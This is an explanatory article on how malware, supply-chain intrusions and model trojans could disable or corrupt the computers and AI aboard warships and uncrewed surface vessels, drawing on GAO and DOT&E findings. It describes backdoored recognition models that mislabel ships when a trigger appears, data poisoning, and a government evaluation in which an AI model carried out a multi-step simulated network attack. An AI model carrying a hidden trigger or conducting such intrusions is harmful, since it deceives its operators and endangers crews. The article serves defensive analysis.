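# Malware, Trojans and Sabotage Against the AI That Runs a Warship

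## What the computers and AI aboard a warship do

Modern warships depend on computers to run their engines, fix their position, track other vessels and aim their weapons, and navies are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to each of these jobs. Some smaller craft have no crew, and software may do all their steering. An enemy who corrupts a vessel's software could leave it stopped, lost or acting on false information without firing at it.

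The AI discussed here is mostly machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training produces a model, a large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "fishing boat". Navies publish little about their ships' weaknesses. Most of the public evidence comes from tests, experimental craft and commercial shipping, and should be applied to front-line warships with caution.

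### The layers of shipboard computing

*Naval Cyber Warfare* (Lanouette, 2016), a Canadian Forces College paper, sorts a warship's computers by whether they let the ship float and move, navigate safely, or fight. The equipment it describes is ten years old, but these categories are still useful. Although the paper counts sensors among the combat systems, they are easier to understand as a separate layer because they contain so much of the AI.

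Machinery control is the lowest level of a warship's computing. Lanouette compares a warship to a miniature city, with its own power generation, water distribution and sewage handling as well as propulsion, ballast and damage control. The computers that control such machinery are called operational technology. Each pump, valve or engine connects to a programmable logic controller, a small computer that turns digital commands into physical movement and sends sensor readings back. The controllers report to a master station, where a person at a console can watch the whole plant and change its settings. Unlike an office network, which can tolerate a late message, a machinery network must deliver commands on time and with the same effect every time, and a failure can wreck equipment or kill people.

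AI at this layer mostly does monitoring. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Naval Capability Development*, a March 2026 research review by Ljulj, Štambuk and Slapničar, describes "digital twins" of warship systems, which are virtual copies that machine learning keeps up to date from sensor data. Engineers can use them to spot abnormal readings and predict breakdowns.

The navigation layer establishes where the ship is and which way it points. Satellite receivers such as GPS give position, and an inertial navigation system works out changes of heading and attitude from the ship's own motion. Other data come from depth and speed sensors, a navigation radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. An electronic chart combines much of this information and can raise an alarm when the ship approaches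 a hazard. The inertial system also sends pitch, roll and yaw to the machinery controls and to the combat system, which needs them to aim guns from a rolling deck. A navigation error can therefore affect gunnery. The AI in this layer plans routes and avoids collisions, and most of the research on it concerns uncrewed craft.

Sensors make up the third layer. Search radars find aircraft and ships, and tracking radars follow a chosen target closely enough to engage it. Passive receivers compare incoming radar signals with a stored library to identify their source. Sonar uses sound to detect and track objects, and Lanouette noted in 2016 that modern sonars already made significant use of neural networks, the layered models behind most current machine learning. Ljulj and colleagues describe a large body of work on convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from images to detect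 and classify vessels in camera or satellite pictures.

The combat management system sits above these. This software merges the ship's sensor data and helps assign its weapons to targets. It keeps a record of every contact, or object the sensors have found, and shows the combined picture to the team in the operations room. Researchers want to add advice to that picture. One study in the review by Ljulj and colleagues matches 28 tactical functions, from detecting a target to assessing the damage, with AI methods that might support them. In another, software agents trained in simulated coastal battles sometimes reinforced existing doctrine and sometimes produced new options.

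Such results are better evidence of what researchers are trying than of what crews now use. Ljulj and colleagues point out that many warships in service predate AI and lack the computing capacity, connected sensors and accessible data that it needs. They find that AI is most mature in uncrewed vessels, where developers have tested perception and path planning at sea as well as in simulation. Doubts about trust, explanation and human oversight still hold AI back in command and control.

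### From a contact to an action

An approaching boat shows how the layers work together. The radar sends out a radio pulse, which bounces off the boat and returns as an echo. The pulse travels at the speed of light, so the delay gives the boat's range (an echo after a ten-thousandth of a second comes from about 15 kilometres away). The direction of the antenna gives its bearing. The software joins repeated echoes into a track, which gives the boat's course and speed.

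Meanwhile a camera passes images to a recognition model, which marks where the boat is, labels it, for example as a "patrol boat", and gives the label a score. A high score means that the image resembles the patrol boats in the training data, but the label can still be wrong. Fusion software then determines whether the radar track and the camera image belong to the same object, usually by matching bearing and time, and may add the identity that the boat broadcasts over AIS.

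The next step is to calculate how close the boat will come. Let **p** be the boat's position relative to the ship and **v** its velocity relative to the ship. If both hold their course and speed, they come closest after a time t = −(**p**·**v**)/|**v**|², at a distance of |**p** + **v**t|. For example, a boat might be 6 nautical miles ahead and half a mile to one side, on the opposite course, with both vessels making 15 knots. They would close at 30 knots and pass half a mile apart in 12 minutes. If the position used in the formula is wrong by half a mile, the result can show a safe passing when a collision is coming, even though the arithmetic is correct and every display looks normal.

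What happens next depends on who is aboard. On a destroyer, the combat management system shows the contact to the operations team, who judge whether it is a threat and decide how to respond. The AI only advises them. If its label for the contact looks odd, an officer can compare it with the radar picture, call the boat by radio or ask a lookout with binoculars. These checks take time, and a supersonic missile leaves very little, so a crew is best able to catch bad advice in slow encounters.

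On a USV, an uncrewed surface vessel, the same track can go straight to a path planner. The planner chooses a heading that avoids the boat and complies with the international collision regulations, then sends it to the rudder and engines. A person may supervise from another ship or from the shore, but their picture comes from the craft's own sensors over a radio link, and nobody is aboard to look outside. Some designers are also removing the means for a sailor to intervene on board. NOMARS, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims for a vessel without human-centred requirements, according to Naval Technology's *NOMARS Programme, US*.

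### Levels of autonomy

Military writers usually describe autonomy by the human's role in the control loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, software proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. With a human on the loop, the software acts while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the action as it happens.

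These labels describe individual functions better than whole ships. A USV might steer around traffic under light supervision while a person makes every decision about weapons. The level of autonomy can also change during a voyage. *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026), a set of US Navy photographs, shows a sailor operating the uncrewed vessel Seahawk through a local remote-control system on 19 April. "Autonomous vessel" on a data sheet therefore means that software can steer the craft, though it may not have been steering on a given day.

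The US Navy introduced a different kind of scale in 2026. In February Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, issued Fighting Instructions that envisage crewed and uncrewed units operating with varying independence. "Delegated Autonomy Levels" are meant to define "what a unit manned or unmanned can do independently", Military Times reported. A unit's level depends partly on its ability to sense the battlespace, work out what matters and deliver effects without waiting for higher headquarters. A US Navy message to the fleet ties the level to "demonstrated situational competency".

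The Navy's scale measures authority, not automation, so a fully crewed destroyer could hold a higher level than a USV that steers itself well. Both matter to an attacker, who gains less by corrupting the software on a craft that needs permission for every action than on one with wide authority. Linking authority to demonstrated competence also assumes that the software at sea is still the software that passed the demonstration and will behave the same way.

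### AI-run vessels in service

On 14 October 2026 the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that a large uncrewed surface vessel had deployed with the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt, a first for any carrier group. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reported that the Navy had not identified the vessel or its payload. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* cited an unnamed person who identified it as Seahawk, a 145-ton, 42-metre craft from the American contractor Leidos. The identification seems reliable because Leidos had announced in September that Seahawk was operating with the group.

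Sources differ on when the carrier left San Diego. The Straits Times gives late September, and The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives 8 October. The Leidos announcement predates both and may refer to the group's training before it left.

Seahawk formally stopped being an experiment on 14 April 2026, when the Navy transferred it to the operational fleet, according to OKDiario's *Primera vez, según Leidos*. It was delivered unarmed in 2021, with surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, according to The Maritime Executive. The Navy has not released details of its current equipment, so it is unknown whether the ship now carries weapons. Cao told his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", but this is better read as an ambition than as a description of Seahawk.

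Nearly everything public about what Seahawk's software can do comes from its supplier, Leidos. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* reports the company's claims that the software can avoid collisions, automatically steer around restricted areas, and switch to other communication paths if the main link fails. Leidos also says that Seahawk reached its waypoints without GPS during testing, and that its sister vessel Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. The company says its vessels and software have accumulated over 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of "safe autonomous operation". It published these totals without a count of how often a person had to intervene, which would be a better measure of the software. Peacetime sailing also doesn't test how the system holds up against someone who is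 trying to corrupt it.

The Corsair, a 24-foot USV from the Texas company Saronic, has seen combat. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed that three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base on 12 July 2026, and called it the first American use of sea drones in combat. These were one-way attack craft, so the vessel itself was the weapon. A month earlier, a Corsair had picked up the two-man crew of an Army helicopter off Oman.

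The extent to which AI steered the July attack is not public. Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026) quotes Saronic on the craft's "embedded AI stack", a phrase from the company's marketing. gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026) notes that a Corsair can run autonomously or under remote supervision, and either mode would fit the confirmed facts. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, told Military Times that there was not yet enough evidence of a meaningful change in the use of uncrewed surface vessels for strikes.

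The US Navy aims for 36 medium USVs by the end of fiscal 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz. Jamison (2026), in *Navy Advances 7 Medium USV Concepts to Prototype Evaluation Phase*, reported that seven designs had gone forward to trials at sea. The shipbuilder HII has delivered two 27-foot prototypes to the US Marine Corps, with AI that combines several sensors and, according to the company, monitors the craft's own health. Baird Maritime's *25USV2401* repeats HII's figure of 12,000 hours at sea for the underlying system across more than 30 platforms. If one autonomy package runs on 30 platforms, a flaw in it could be on all of them and lead to what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent systems at once.

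Other navies have disclosed less about their AI. Ukraine used cheap USVs to push Russia's Black Sea Fleet onto the defensive, and Iran and Yemen's Houthis have sent one-way naval drones against shipping, as Anadolu's *US sea drones enter combat* recounts. A person can steer such craft by radio, so these cases are weak evidence about AI. The Royal Navy has an experimental craft, Bauza. South Korea's navy took part in a demonstration near Long Beach, California, in which the shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the American defence company Anduril ran a 368-ton former US Navy support vessel on their combined software for about three and a half hours. The companies say the trial included emergency responses to system failures, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* (2026).

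The record on China is even thinner. Ljulj and colleagues cite the goal of making the People's Liberation Army a world-class military by mid-century, with AI at the centre of the effort, but this does not show which Chinese vessels, if any, are controlled by software. For now, most of the available information about AI-run warships concerns American ones, which reflects both what governments choose to publish and what they have built.

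### Malware, model trojans and the ways a system can fail

Malware is software designed to damage, disrupt or secretly control a computer. A virus is malware that attaches to another program or file and copies itself when someone runs or opens that host. A worm needs no host and copies itself from machine to machine across a network. A trojan looks like useful software, or is hidden inside it, and does harm once installed. Unlike a virus or a worm, it does not normally spread by itself. All of these are instructions that a computer executes, and they can attack any layer of the ship, whether or not that layer uses AI.

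A model trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a trained AI model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a recognition model could label every ship correctly in testing but call any ship with a certain marking on its hull a fishing boat. The behaviour is stored in the model's numerical parameters, so a scanner that searches for malicious code may not detect it. An attacker can plant a trojan through data poisoning, which means altering the data the model learns from. Trojans are also a problem for any rule that grants an AI autonomy once it has demonstrated competence, because the model performs competently until the trigger appears.

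Whatever the method, an attack affects the ship in one of two ways. In a loss of availability, a system stops working, as when a screen goes dark, an engine shuts down, or a model returns no answer. A loss of integrity means that the system keeps running but its output is wrong. Lanouette makes the same distinction for navigation malware, which can either make equipment unresponsive at a chosen time or place or manipulate the information inside it. In the table below, the entries for the combat management system also come from Lanouette, and the others extend the idea to the remaining layers.

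| Layer | Loss of availability | Loss of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery control | Engines, power or cooling stop, or the crew has to run them by hand | The console shows normal readings while equipment runs outside its limits |
| Navigation | Position and chart displays freeze or go blank | The ship follows a believable track to the wrong place |
| Sensors and recognition models | Contacts vanish or arrive without labels | A warship appears as a fishing boat |
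| Combat management system | Missiles will not fire, or radars shut down | A friendly ship appears as hostile |

A system that stops working is easy to notice. The crew of a destroyer can switch to paper charts, hand controls or another sensor, and a USV can enter a fallback state, a reduced mode such as stopping or handing control to a person. Wrong output gives no obvious sign of failure, so the ship may act on it for hours. Lanouette calls the relabelling of friendly contacts "much more ominous" than a shutdown because it could lead a crew to fire on its own side. Once officers learn that one display has been false, they also have reason to doubt the others, including those that are accurate.

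Neither form of failure has to sink the ship. Naval officers speak of a mission kill when damage or disruption leaves a ship afloat but unable to do its task. A mission kill may last for minutes or for months in a dockyard, and it is judged only against the task the ship had at the time. A destroyer that loses its combat management system can still steam home, but it cannot defend the carrier it is escorting. A USV on surveillance duty has the task of gathering information, so false contact reports can amount to a mission kill even while its engines run and it holds its course. A one-way attack craft has one task and one attempt at it, so a navigation error that lasts until it passes the target is enough for a mission kill.

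## How malicious software gets aboard

Malware that can stop an engine or relabel a contact may be on a ship's computers long before the crew notices anything. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes attackers who take the easiest way in, widen their access and then wait for a useful moment. A ship could therefore leave port with the malware already installed.

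The study uses the Pentagon's terms for the kinds of access an attacker might have. An insider is an authorised user with physical access to the system. A near-sider has physical access but no authorisation, like a visitor on a tour of a Navy ship. A remote user has neither. A contractor's technician could be an insider or a near-sider, depending on whether they have a login.

### Routes onto the ship

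The table sets out the main routes. Its lead times are rough estimates based on how navies build and maintain ships, not measurements.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | When the attacker needs it | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and shipyards | A foothold in a company that makes, installs or configures equipment | Often years before the ship fights | Supplier vetting, inspection of parts and code, tests before delivery |
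| Software and model updates | The computers on which a supplier builds or releases updates | Before the next release, often months ahead | Digital signatures, and trials on a separate copy of the system |
| Maintenance equipment and removable media | A laptop, memory stick or disc that someone will connect to the ship | Before the next repair or file transfer | Scanning, and devices reserved for work on the ship |
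| Insiders | A person with a login or a job aboard | Before that person's posting or visit | Background checks, and limits on what each user can change |
| Satellite and shore links | A shore computer that the ship trusts, or a signal that its receivers will process | From months ahead to the day itself | Encryption, identity checks, and filters between networks |

A warship's software comes from many companies. GAO noted that many weapon systems use commercial and open-source software and are exposed to any flaws in it. Officials also told GAO that the offices managing weapons programmes may not know which industrial control systems their weapons contain. A navy can't inspect a component that is missing from its records. Malicious software can also get in at the shipyard, where installers connect and configure equipment from many suppliers before the full crew arrives to look after it.

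This route is slow and uncertain for the attacker. Construction takes years, and in that time the yard may replace the corrupted part or the navy may change the software around it. Detailed knowledge of the design improves the odds, and GAO points out that attackers who know more about a system have more ways to attack it. Defense Daily's *Navy Releases Report Detailing Widespread Data Losses To Cyber Attacks* describes a US Navy report on thefts of critical data over several years.

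In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions, recommends cyber assessments of supply chains and of the "software factories" that produce military code. The Pentagon's cyber testing guidance has an appendix on supply chains and a separately published one on AI-enabled systems, according to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre. The guidance doesn't show how many ships have been tested this way.

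A ship receives software updates throughout its life, so an attacker who missed the construction period gets further chances. The main barrier is a digital signature, a code that the supplier computes from the update file with a secret key. The ship's computer uses a matching public key to check that the file came from the supplier and that nobody has altered it since. But a signature can't show that the file was clean when the supplier signed it. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had put a trojan into network-management software from the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the infected software. The known victims were office networks, including some in the US government, not ships.

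AI adds model files to this traffic. A navy that retrains a recognition model has to send a file of new parameters to every vessel that uses the model. That file could contain a model trojan. It could also carry ordinary malware, because some model formats can hold program code as well as numbers. An infected memory stick might reach only one USV, but a corrupted model release could cause a common-mode failure across the fleet.

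Refusing updates would leave known flaws in place. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to apply security patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed systems can receive patches only when they return to particular locations. Meanwhile, attackers can learn where the flaw is from the developer's public announcement of the patch.

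Maintenance gives attackers another way in. Engineers connect laptops to engines, radars and controllers to read faults or change settings, and crews carry files by hand between computers that are not connected. An attacker can infect a laptop in a contractor's office and wait for its owner to take it aboard. Scanners catch known malware more reliably than new malware. A stricter rule is to reserve certain laptops for the ship and keep them off the internet, but those laptops still need updates, which could also carry malware.

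An insider already has some of the access that other attackers must work for. One weapon system in GAO's study adequately kept out remote users but not insiders and near-siders. Another limited what each user could do but left its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and gain the administrator's privileges. A loyal insider can also do harm, for instance by plugging in an infected phone to charge it. An uncrewed vessel has no sailors at sea to make this mistake, but it still depends on technicians in port and has nobody living aboard to challenge a stranger.

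An attacker who can't get near the ship could try its satellite and shore links. GAO reported that weapon systems connect to the Pentagon's wider network and sometimes to contractors' networks. Logistics and personnel systems may use the same networks, so an intruder might move from a poorly protected office system towards a better protected one. Radios and radar receivers also take in signals from outside. DOT&E reported that "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio caused critical mission disruptions in fiscal year 2023. That finding covers US forces in general, so it doesn't show whether any ships were affected.

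An intrusion through a shore network usually takes preparation, whereas a radio attack might need only the right signal on the day. GAO (2025) cites an assessment by US agencies that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, is seeking access to American infrastructure networks for use in a future crisis. The assessment concerns civilian infrastructure, not warships, but it shows that states think it worthwhile to gain access well before they need it. A warship also relies on ports, power and communications ashore.

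### Why isolated networks still catch malware

An air-gapped network has no direct connection to the internet, so an attacker can't log in from another country. But the network still has to exchange information with the outside world. Navigators need new charts, engineers need software fixes, and the operations room team needs fresh data on foreign radars. Someone carries these files across on a disc or memory stick. If a worm has infected the outside computer the files came from, it can copy itself onto the device and run when a sailor opens the device on the isolated network. It can then spread over the ship's internal cables.

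Small risks add up over a long deployment, so even a good scanner is not enough when transfers are frequent. Suppose, using invented figures, that one transfer in a thousand carries malware past the scanner and that the crew makes ten transfers a week for 26 weeks. If the transfers are independent, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.999²⁶⁰, or about 23 per cent.

Some isolated systems also have connections their owners overlook. GAO found that a weapon system without its own network link might connect to an electrical system that reaches the public internet. It compared the problem with the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target, in which intruders entered through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor. Target's payment system had no direct internet connection, but it shared a network with a system the intruders could reach.

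In 2008, someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware spread through US Central Command's unclassified systems and its classified network, which was separate from the public internet. William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary, gave the official account in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency, although *Wired* reported that year that some people involved in the clean-up doubted that one was responsible. The Pentagon banned removable drives in November 2008, and press accounts put the clean-up at about 14 months.

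Isolation still makes the attacker's job harder. Malware behind an air gap can't easily receive new orders or send back what it finds, so its author has to predict the ship's software and decide in advance what should set off the attack. If the author guesses wrong, the malware may do nothing, or it may crash a computer early and draw attention. A USV under remote supervision has less of this protection because it needs a working link to operate.

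### The naval infections of January 2009

The Conficker worm was on two navies' networks in the same month. It infected millions of Windows computers around the world, spreading over networks and on memory sticks. Microsoft had released a patch in October 2008 for the main flaw the worm used, but many organisations had not yet installed it.

In Britain the infection began on 6 January 2009, according to the Ministry of Defence. It reached administrative offices and spread to desktop computers aboard Royal Navy warships and submarines, where crews used the NavyStar network to manage stores and personnel and to send email, including messages home. Crews lost some of these services, but the ministry said that weapons and navigation systems were unaffected.

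The French Navy found Conficker on its internal network, Intramar, in mid-January and cut that network off from others to contain the worm. Officials suspected that someone had brought it in on a memory stick. French press reports said that naval Rafale fighters stayed on the ground for two days because their crews couldn't download flight plans. The reports described no infection of the aircraft.

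The two cases show that common malware can get onto warships without anyone targeting them, but not that it can reach a gun or a rudder. Conficker spread between Windows machines and had no instructions for naval equipment, so the British result is reassuring mainly about untargeted infections. An attacker who had studied the ship could design malware to cross from the office network to the machinery or combat systems, if some path connected them.

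### What testers found between 2012 and 2017

GAO's 2018 study remains the best-known public evidence on the security of American weapons. Its auditors reviewed reports of attacks by Pentagon test teams on weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major programmes operationally tested in those years had flaws an enemy could have used to defeat their missions.

The testers often needed little skill. One two-person team gained access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. Several teams could look up passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the defaults when installing the software. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, although a test official told GAO that such times mean little because a real enemy can spend months trying to break in. A team that took over the operators' screens could watch them work and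 manipulate the system.

Many operators didn't realise that they were under attack. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately tried to be noticed. When testers rebooted one system to simulate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Developers in one programme had also corrected only one of 20 flaws from a previous assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

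GAO withheld the names of the systems for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell which findings came from ships. Each example described one system on one date, and developers had time to fix the flaws before the weapon entered service. Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that this help stood in for the time and money available to a capable state.

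The tests may have understated the danger. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its target. The teams mostly imitated attackers of low or moderate ability and generally did not test industrial control systems, which is a serious gap for ships because those systems run the engines and fire suppression. The tests did not cover counterfeit parts either. GAO's evidence indicates that basic weaknesses were common in that generation of weapons, but it can't show what percentage of warships are vulnerable today.

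### Findings since 2018

The Pentagon had already issued or revised at least 15 policies and guidance documents since 2014, by GAO's count, but GAO warned that changes to requirements applied mainly to new programmes and could take many years to reach weapons in service. In 2021 GAO found that cybersecurity requirements were missing or unclear in contracts for programmes it reviewed, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. Late programmes add to the wait, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that the department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and that some of its most expensive programmes are postponing milestones.

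The latest overall figures come from DOT&E's annual report of March 2026. In fiscal 2025 the office judged six of 12 weapon systems survivable, two partially survivable and four not. It attributed the shortfalls mainly to weaknesses against cyberattack. Over the previous nine years it judged only 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 per cent.

The rise from 30 to 50 per cent is weak evidence of improvement. If each of 12 systems had a 30 per cent chance of passing, six or more would pass about 12 per cent of the time. The systems also differ from year to year and include aircraft and army equipment, and the assessment covers other threats as well. DOT&E reports that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testers, so part of a system may be untested even when the result is favourable.

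Tests of whole ships are harder to arrange. The US Navy tested the cyber defences of the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford at the pier in March 2024, including some of its industrial control systems, according to DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*. It tested the combat system at a land site that was not accredited for such tests. The Navy believes it now has enough data, but DOT&E disagrees and will publish its full assessment only after a test at sea. A ship under way uses its satellite links, sensors and machinery together, so a test at the pier can miss some connections an attacker would use.

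The Navy's newest destroyers are at an earlier stage of testing. DOT&E reported that the Navy took delivery of the first one with the latest version of the Aegis combat system in June 2023, but still expected to submit the cyber test plan for approval during fiscal 2026. Operational testing should finish in fiscal 2028. The ship therefore joined the fleet before independent testers could fully assess whether its software is secure, though the delay isn't evidence either way.

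DOT&E may also be less able to provide such answers. GAO found in June 2026 that staff cuts had limited the office's ability to oversee tests, according to Legis1, a legislative news service. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025. Its staff feared that more weapons could reach the forces with unresolved limitations.

### Whether AI makes intrusion cheaper

AI models can now do some of the work that once required a skilled human intruder. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated corporate networks, called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that human experts would need 20 hours to finish it.

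Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and was the first model to finish it, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. A later version succeeded in six of ten and became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Success was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per attempt, and AISI expected more computing power to improve the results.

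Repeated attempts matter because software is easy to run again. If the attempts are independent, a 30 per cent success rate gives a 66 per cent chance of at least one success in three tries, and a 60 per cent rate gives 94 per cent. A failed attempt had no consequences on the range, but on a defended network it could alert the crew, who might close the opening before the next try.

The range was also easier than a defended network in other ways. AISI's staff gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Getting that access is the hardest part of attacking many warships. The range also had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems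 by itself once someone had gained access. A year earlier, AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem had acknowledged in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that older tests represented defensive monitoring poorly, and had explained the institute's plans for more realistic networks.

A warship has different defences from an office network, and its controllers and combat software are less common than office programs, so an AI model's training data probably includes fewer examples of them. The largest models run in data centres and would need to exchange messages steadily with the network under attack, which would be interrupted if the ship had a narrow satellite link or none at all. The attacker could use AI to write the malware in advance, but the malware would then have to handle anything unexpected without the model's help.

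AI probably helps intruders most on shore. A small supplier's office network, or the contractor network that prepares updates for a fleet of USVs, is much more like AISI's range than a destroyer is. An attacker could use a model to search many such companies for a weak one, then reach the ship through an update or a technician's laptop. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a warship, and AISI's tests did not measure it.

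Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own code. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the balance between attack and defence is "not predetermined" and depends partly on choices about research and deployment. Ships are at a disadvantage because they are slow to patch. A supplier might find and correct a flaw within days, but a deployed vessel that has to wait for tests and a port visit could run the old version for months. During that time, an attacker could use AI to work out from the published patch how to exploit the flaw.

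## How malware can cripple the machinery and computers the AI depends on

Malware aboard a warship can disable its AI without altering the model. The model runs on a processor that needs electricity, cooling and a steady supply of data, and if malware cuts off any of these, the ship loses the model's help. Retraining the model or inspecting it for trojans does not protect against this kind of attack.

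How much the loss matters depends on the AI's job. A destroyer's officers lose an adviser, while a USV loses its helmsman.

### What the AI needs to keep running

The times in this table are estimates based on how such equipment generally behaves, not measurements from warships.

| Dependency | What its loss does to the AI | How fast | What a crew could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The computers stop and lose unsaved data | A fraction of a second, or minutes to hours with a backup battery | Start another generator, reset breakers by hand, switch off less important equipment |
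| Cooling | Processors slow down, then shut down | From under a minute to tens of minutes | Open cabinets, set up fans, turn off some computers |
| Processors | The model stops or answers too late | Seconds | Restart, reload clean software, do the AI's job themselves |
| Network | The model gets no new data, and its commands reach nothing | Under a second | Pass information by voice, use controls beside the machinery |
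| Clock signal | Reports from different sensors no longer match in time | At once if the time is wrong, hours or days if the signal only disappears | Compare clocks, rely on the ship's own timekeeping |
| Position signal | The planner becomes less certain where the ship is | Minutes to days, depending on the inertial system | Take bearings on landmarks, use radar and paper charts |
| Sensor feeds | Contacts vanish or stop moving on the display | Seconds | Use another sensor or a lookout |

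Losing electricity stops the AI most abruptly. A computer's power supply stores enough energy for only a few hundredths of a second, so without a battery even a brief interruption forces a restart. The computer may then take minutes to load its software and rebuild its tracks from new radar echoes. A series of short power cuts can therefore disable the AI for much longer than the cuts last.

Malware can also slow the AI without cutting its power, by using up processor time. Suppose a recognition model needs a tenth of a second for each image. If malware takes 80 per cent of the processor's time, each image takes half a second. A boat closing at 30 knots moves about eight metres in that time, which hardly matters, but a missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 350 metres.

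Clock errors have a similar effect, because fusion software matches reports partly by their times. If one clock is wrong by Δt, an object moving at speed v appears vΔt out of place. An error of one second misplaces the boat by 15 metres and the missile by 700 metres. Losing an outside time signal is less urgent than receiving a wrong time, because an ordinary quartz clock that drifts by one part in a million gains or loses only about 0.09 seconds a day. That would misplace the missile by about 60 metres after the first day.

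If the ship has a good inertial system, losing satellite positioning does harm gradually, as the system's error grows without correction. A frozen sensor feed is more dangerous because the display still shows old data. A boat closing at 30 knots covers half a nautical mile in a minute. If its track stays frozen for that minute, the planner may steer toward water that the boat now occupies.

A crew could compensate for most of these failures, at least for a while, but only after noticing them. Sailors can run an engine from the controls beside it and pass orders by telephone, but while doing so they can't fight fires or repair damage. If a navy has cut the crew because computers do the routine work, fewer sailors will be available to take over when the computers stop.

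### The power and cooling loop

Computers on a modern ship help manage the generators and cooling plant, and depend on them for power and cooling. War on the Rocks' *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* describes how a fault can spread between the machinery and the computers on an uncrewed vessel. Unstable power interrupts communications, and poor cooling can shut down hardware or cause data loss. The computers are then less able to monitor and correct the machinery, so the original fault gets worse.

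Suppose malware slows the pump that circulates chilled water while the console still shows normal flow. The computer room warms up, and the processors slow down to avoid damage. The machinery software then runs late and may fail to share the electrical load between generators in time. If an overloaded generator trips, the computers lose power too, including those that would have started another generator.

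Once cooling stops, the temperature in a compartment rises at a rate of roughly P/C, where P is the rate at which the computers give off heat and C is the heat that the air and metal around them absorb for each degree of warming. With invented figures of 20 kilowatts for P and 600 kilojoules per degree for C, the compartment warms by 2°C a minute and goes from 22°C to 45°C in under 12 minutes. Switching off half the computers doubles that time. Heat escaping through the walls would extend it further, but a processor cooled by liquid pumped directly over it could overheat within a minute of the pump stopping.

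Some parts of the loop can keep working when others fail, which helps the defender. A controller on a pump or engine can usually keep running on its last settings after the central computers fail, and a battery can power the computers during a short power cut. Recovery from a complete blackout is harder, because the computers need power before they can help restore it. Crewed ships have emergency generators and engineers who can start machinery by hand. Designers of a USV have to build that recovery into equipment that works without the main computers.

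War on the Rocks mainly discusses accidental breakdowns. Its example is the Mayflower, an uncrewed IBM research ship that crossed the Atlantic in 2022. The sensors and machine-learning systems worked flawlessly, but the ship had an electrical problem during the crossing, and a broken metal coupling on its generator had ended an earlier attempt. A team on shore spotted both failures before they became catastrophic. One small research vessel can't show how often warships would have such trouble.

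Small faults are also harder to catch when nobody is aboard. Diesel engines need daily checks, and a sailor may hear an odd noise or notice water in the oil while every gauge is still within its limits. Sea life can clog the cooling-water inlets, and rough seas can shake a circuit card loose. In 2021, the US Office of Naval Research asked industry for a power system that would need no scheduled maintenance for more than 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. Malware could slowly wear out a pump for much of that time before a technician inspected it, unless remote monitoring caught the change.

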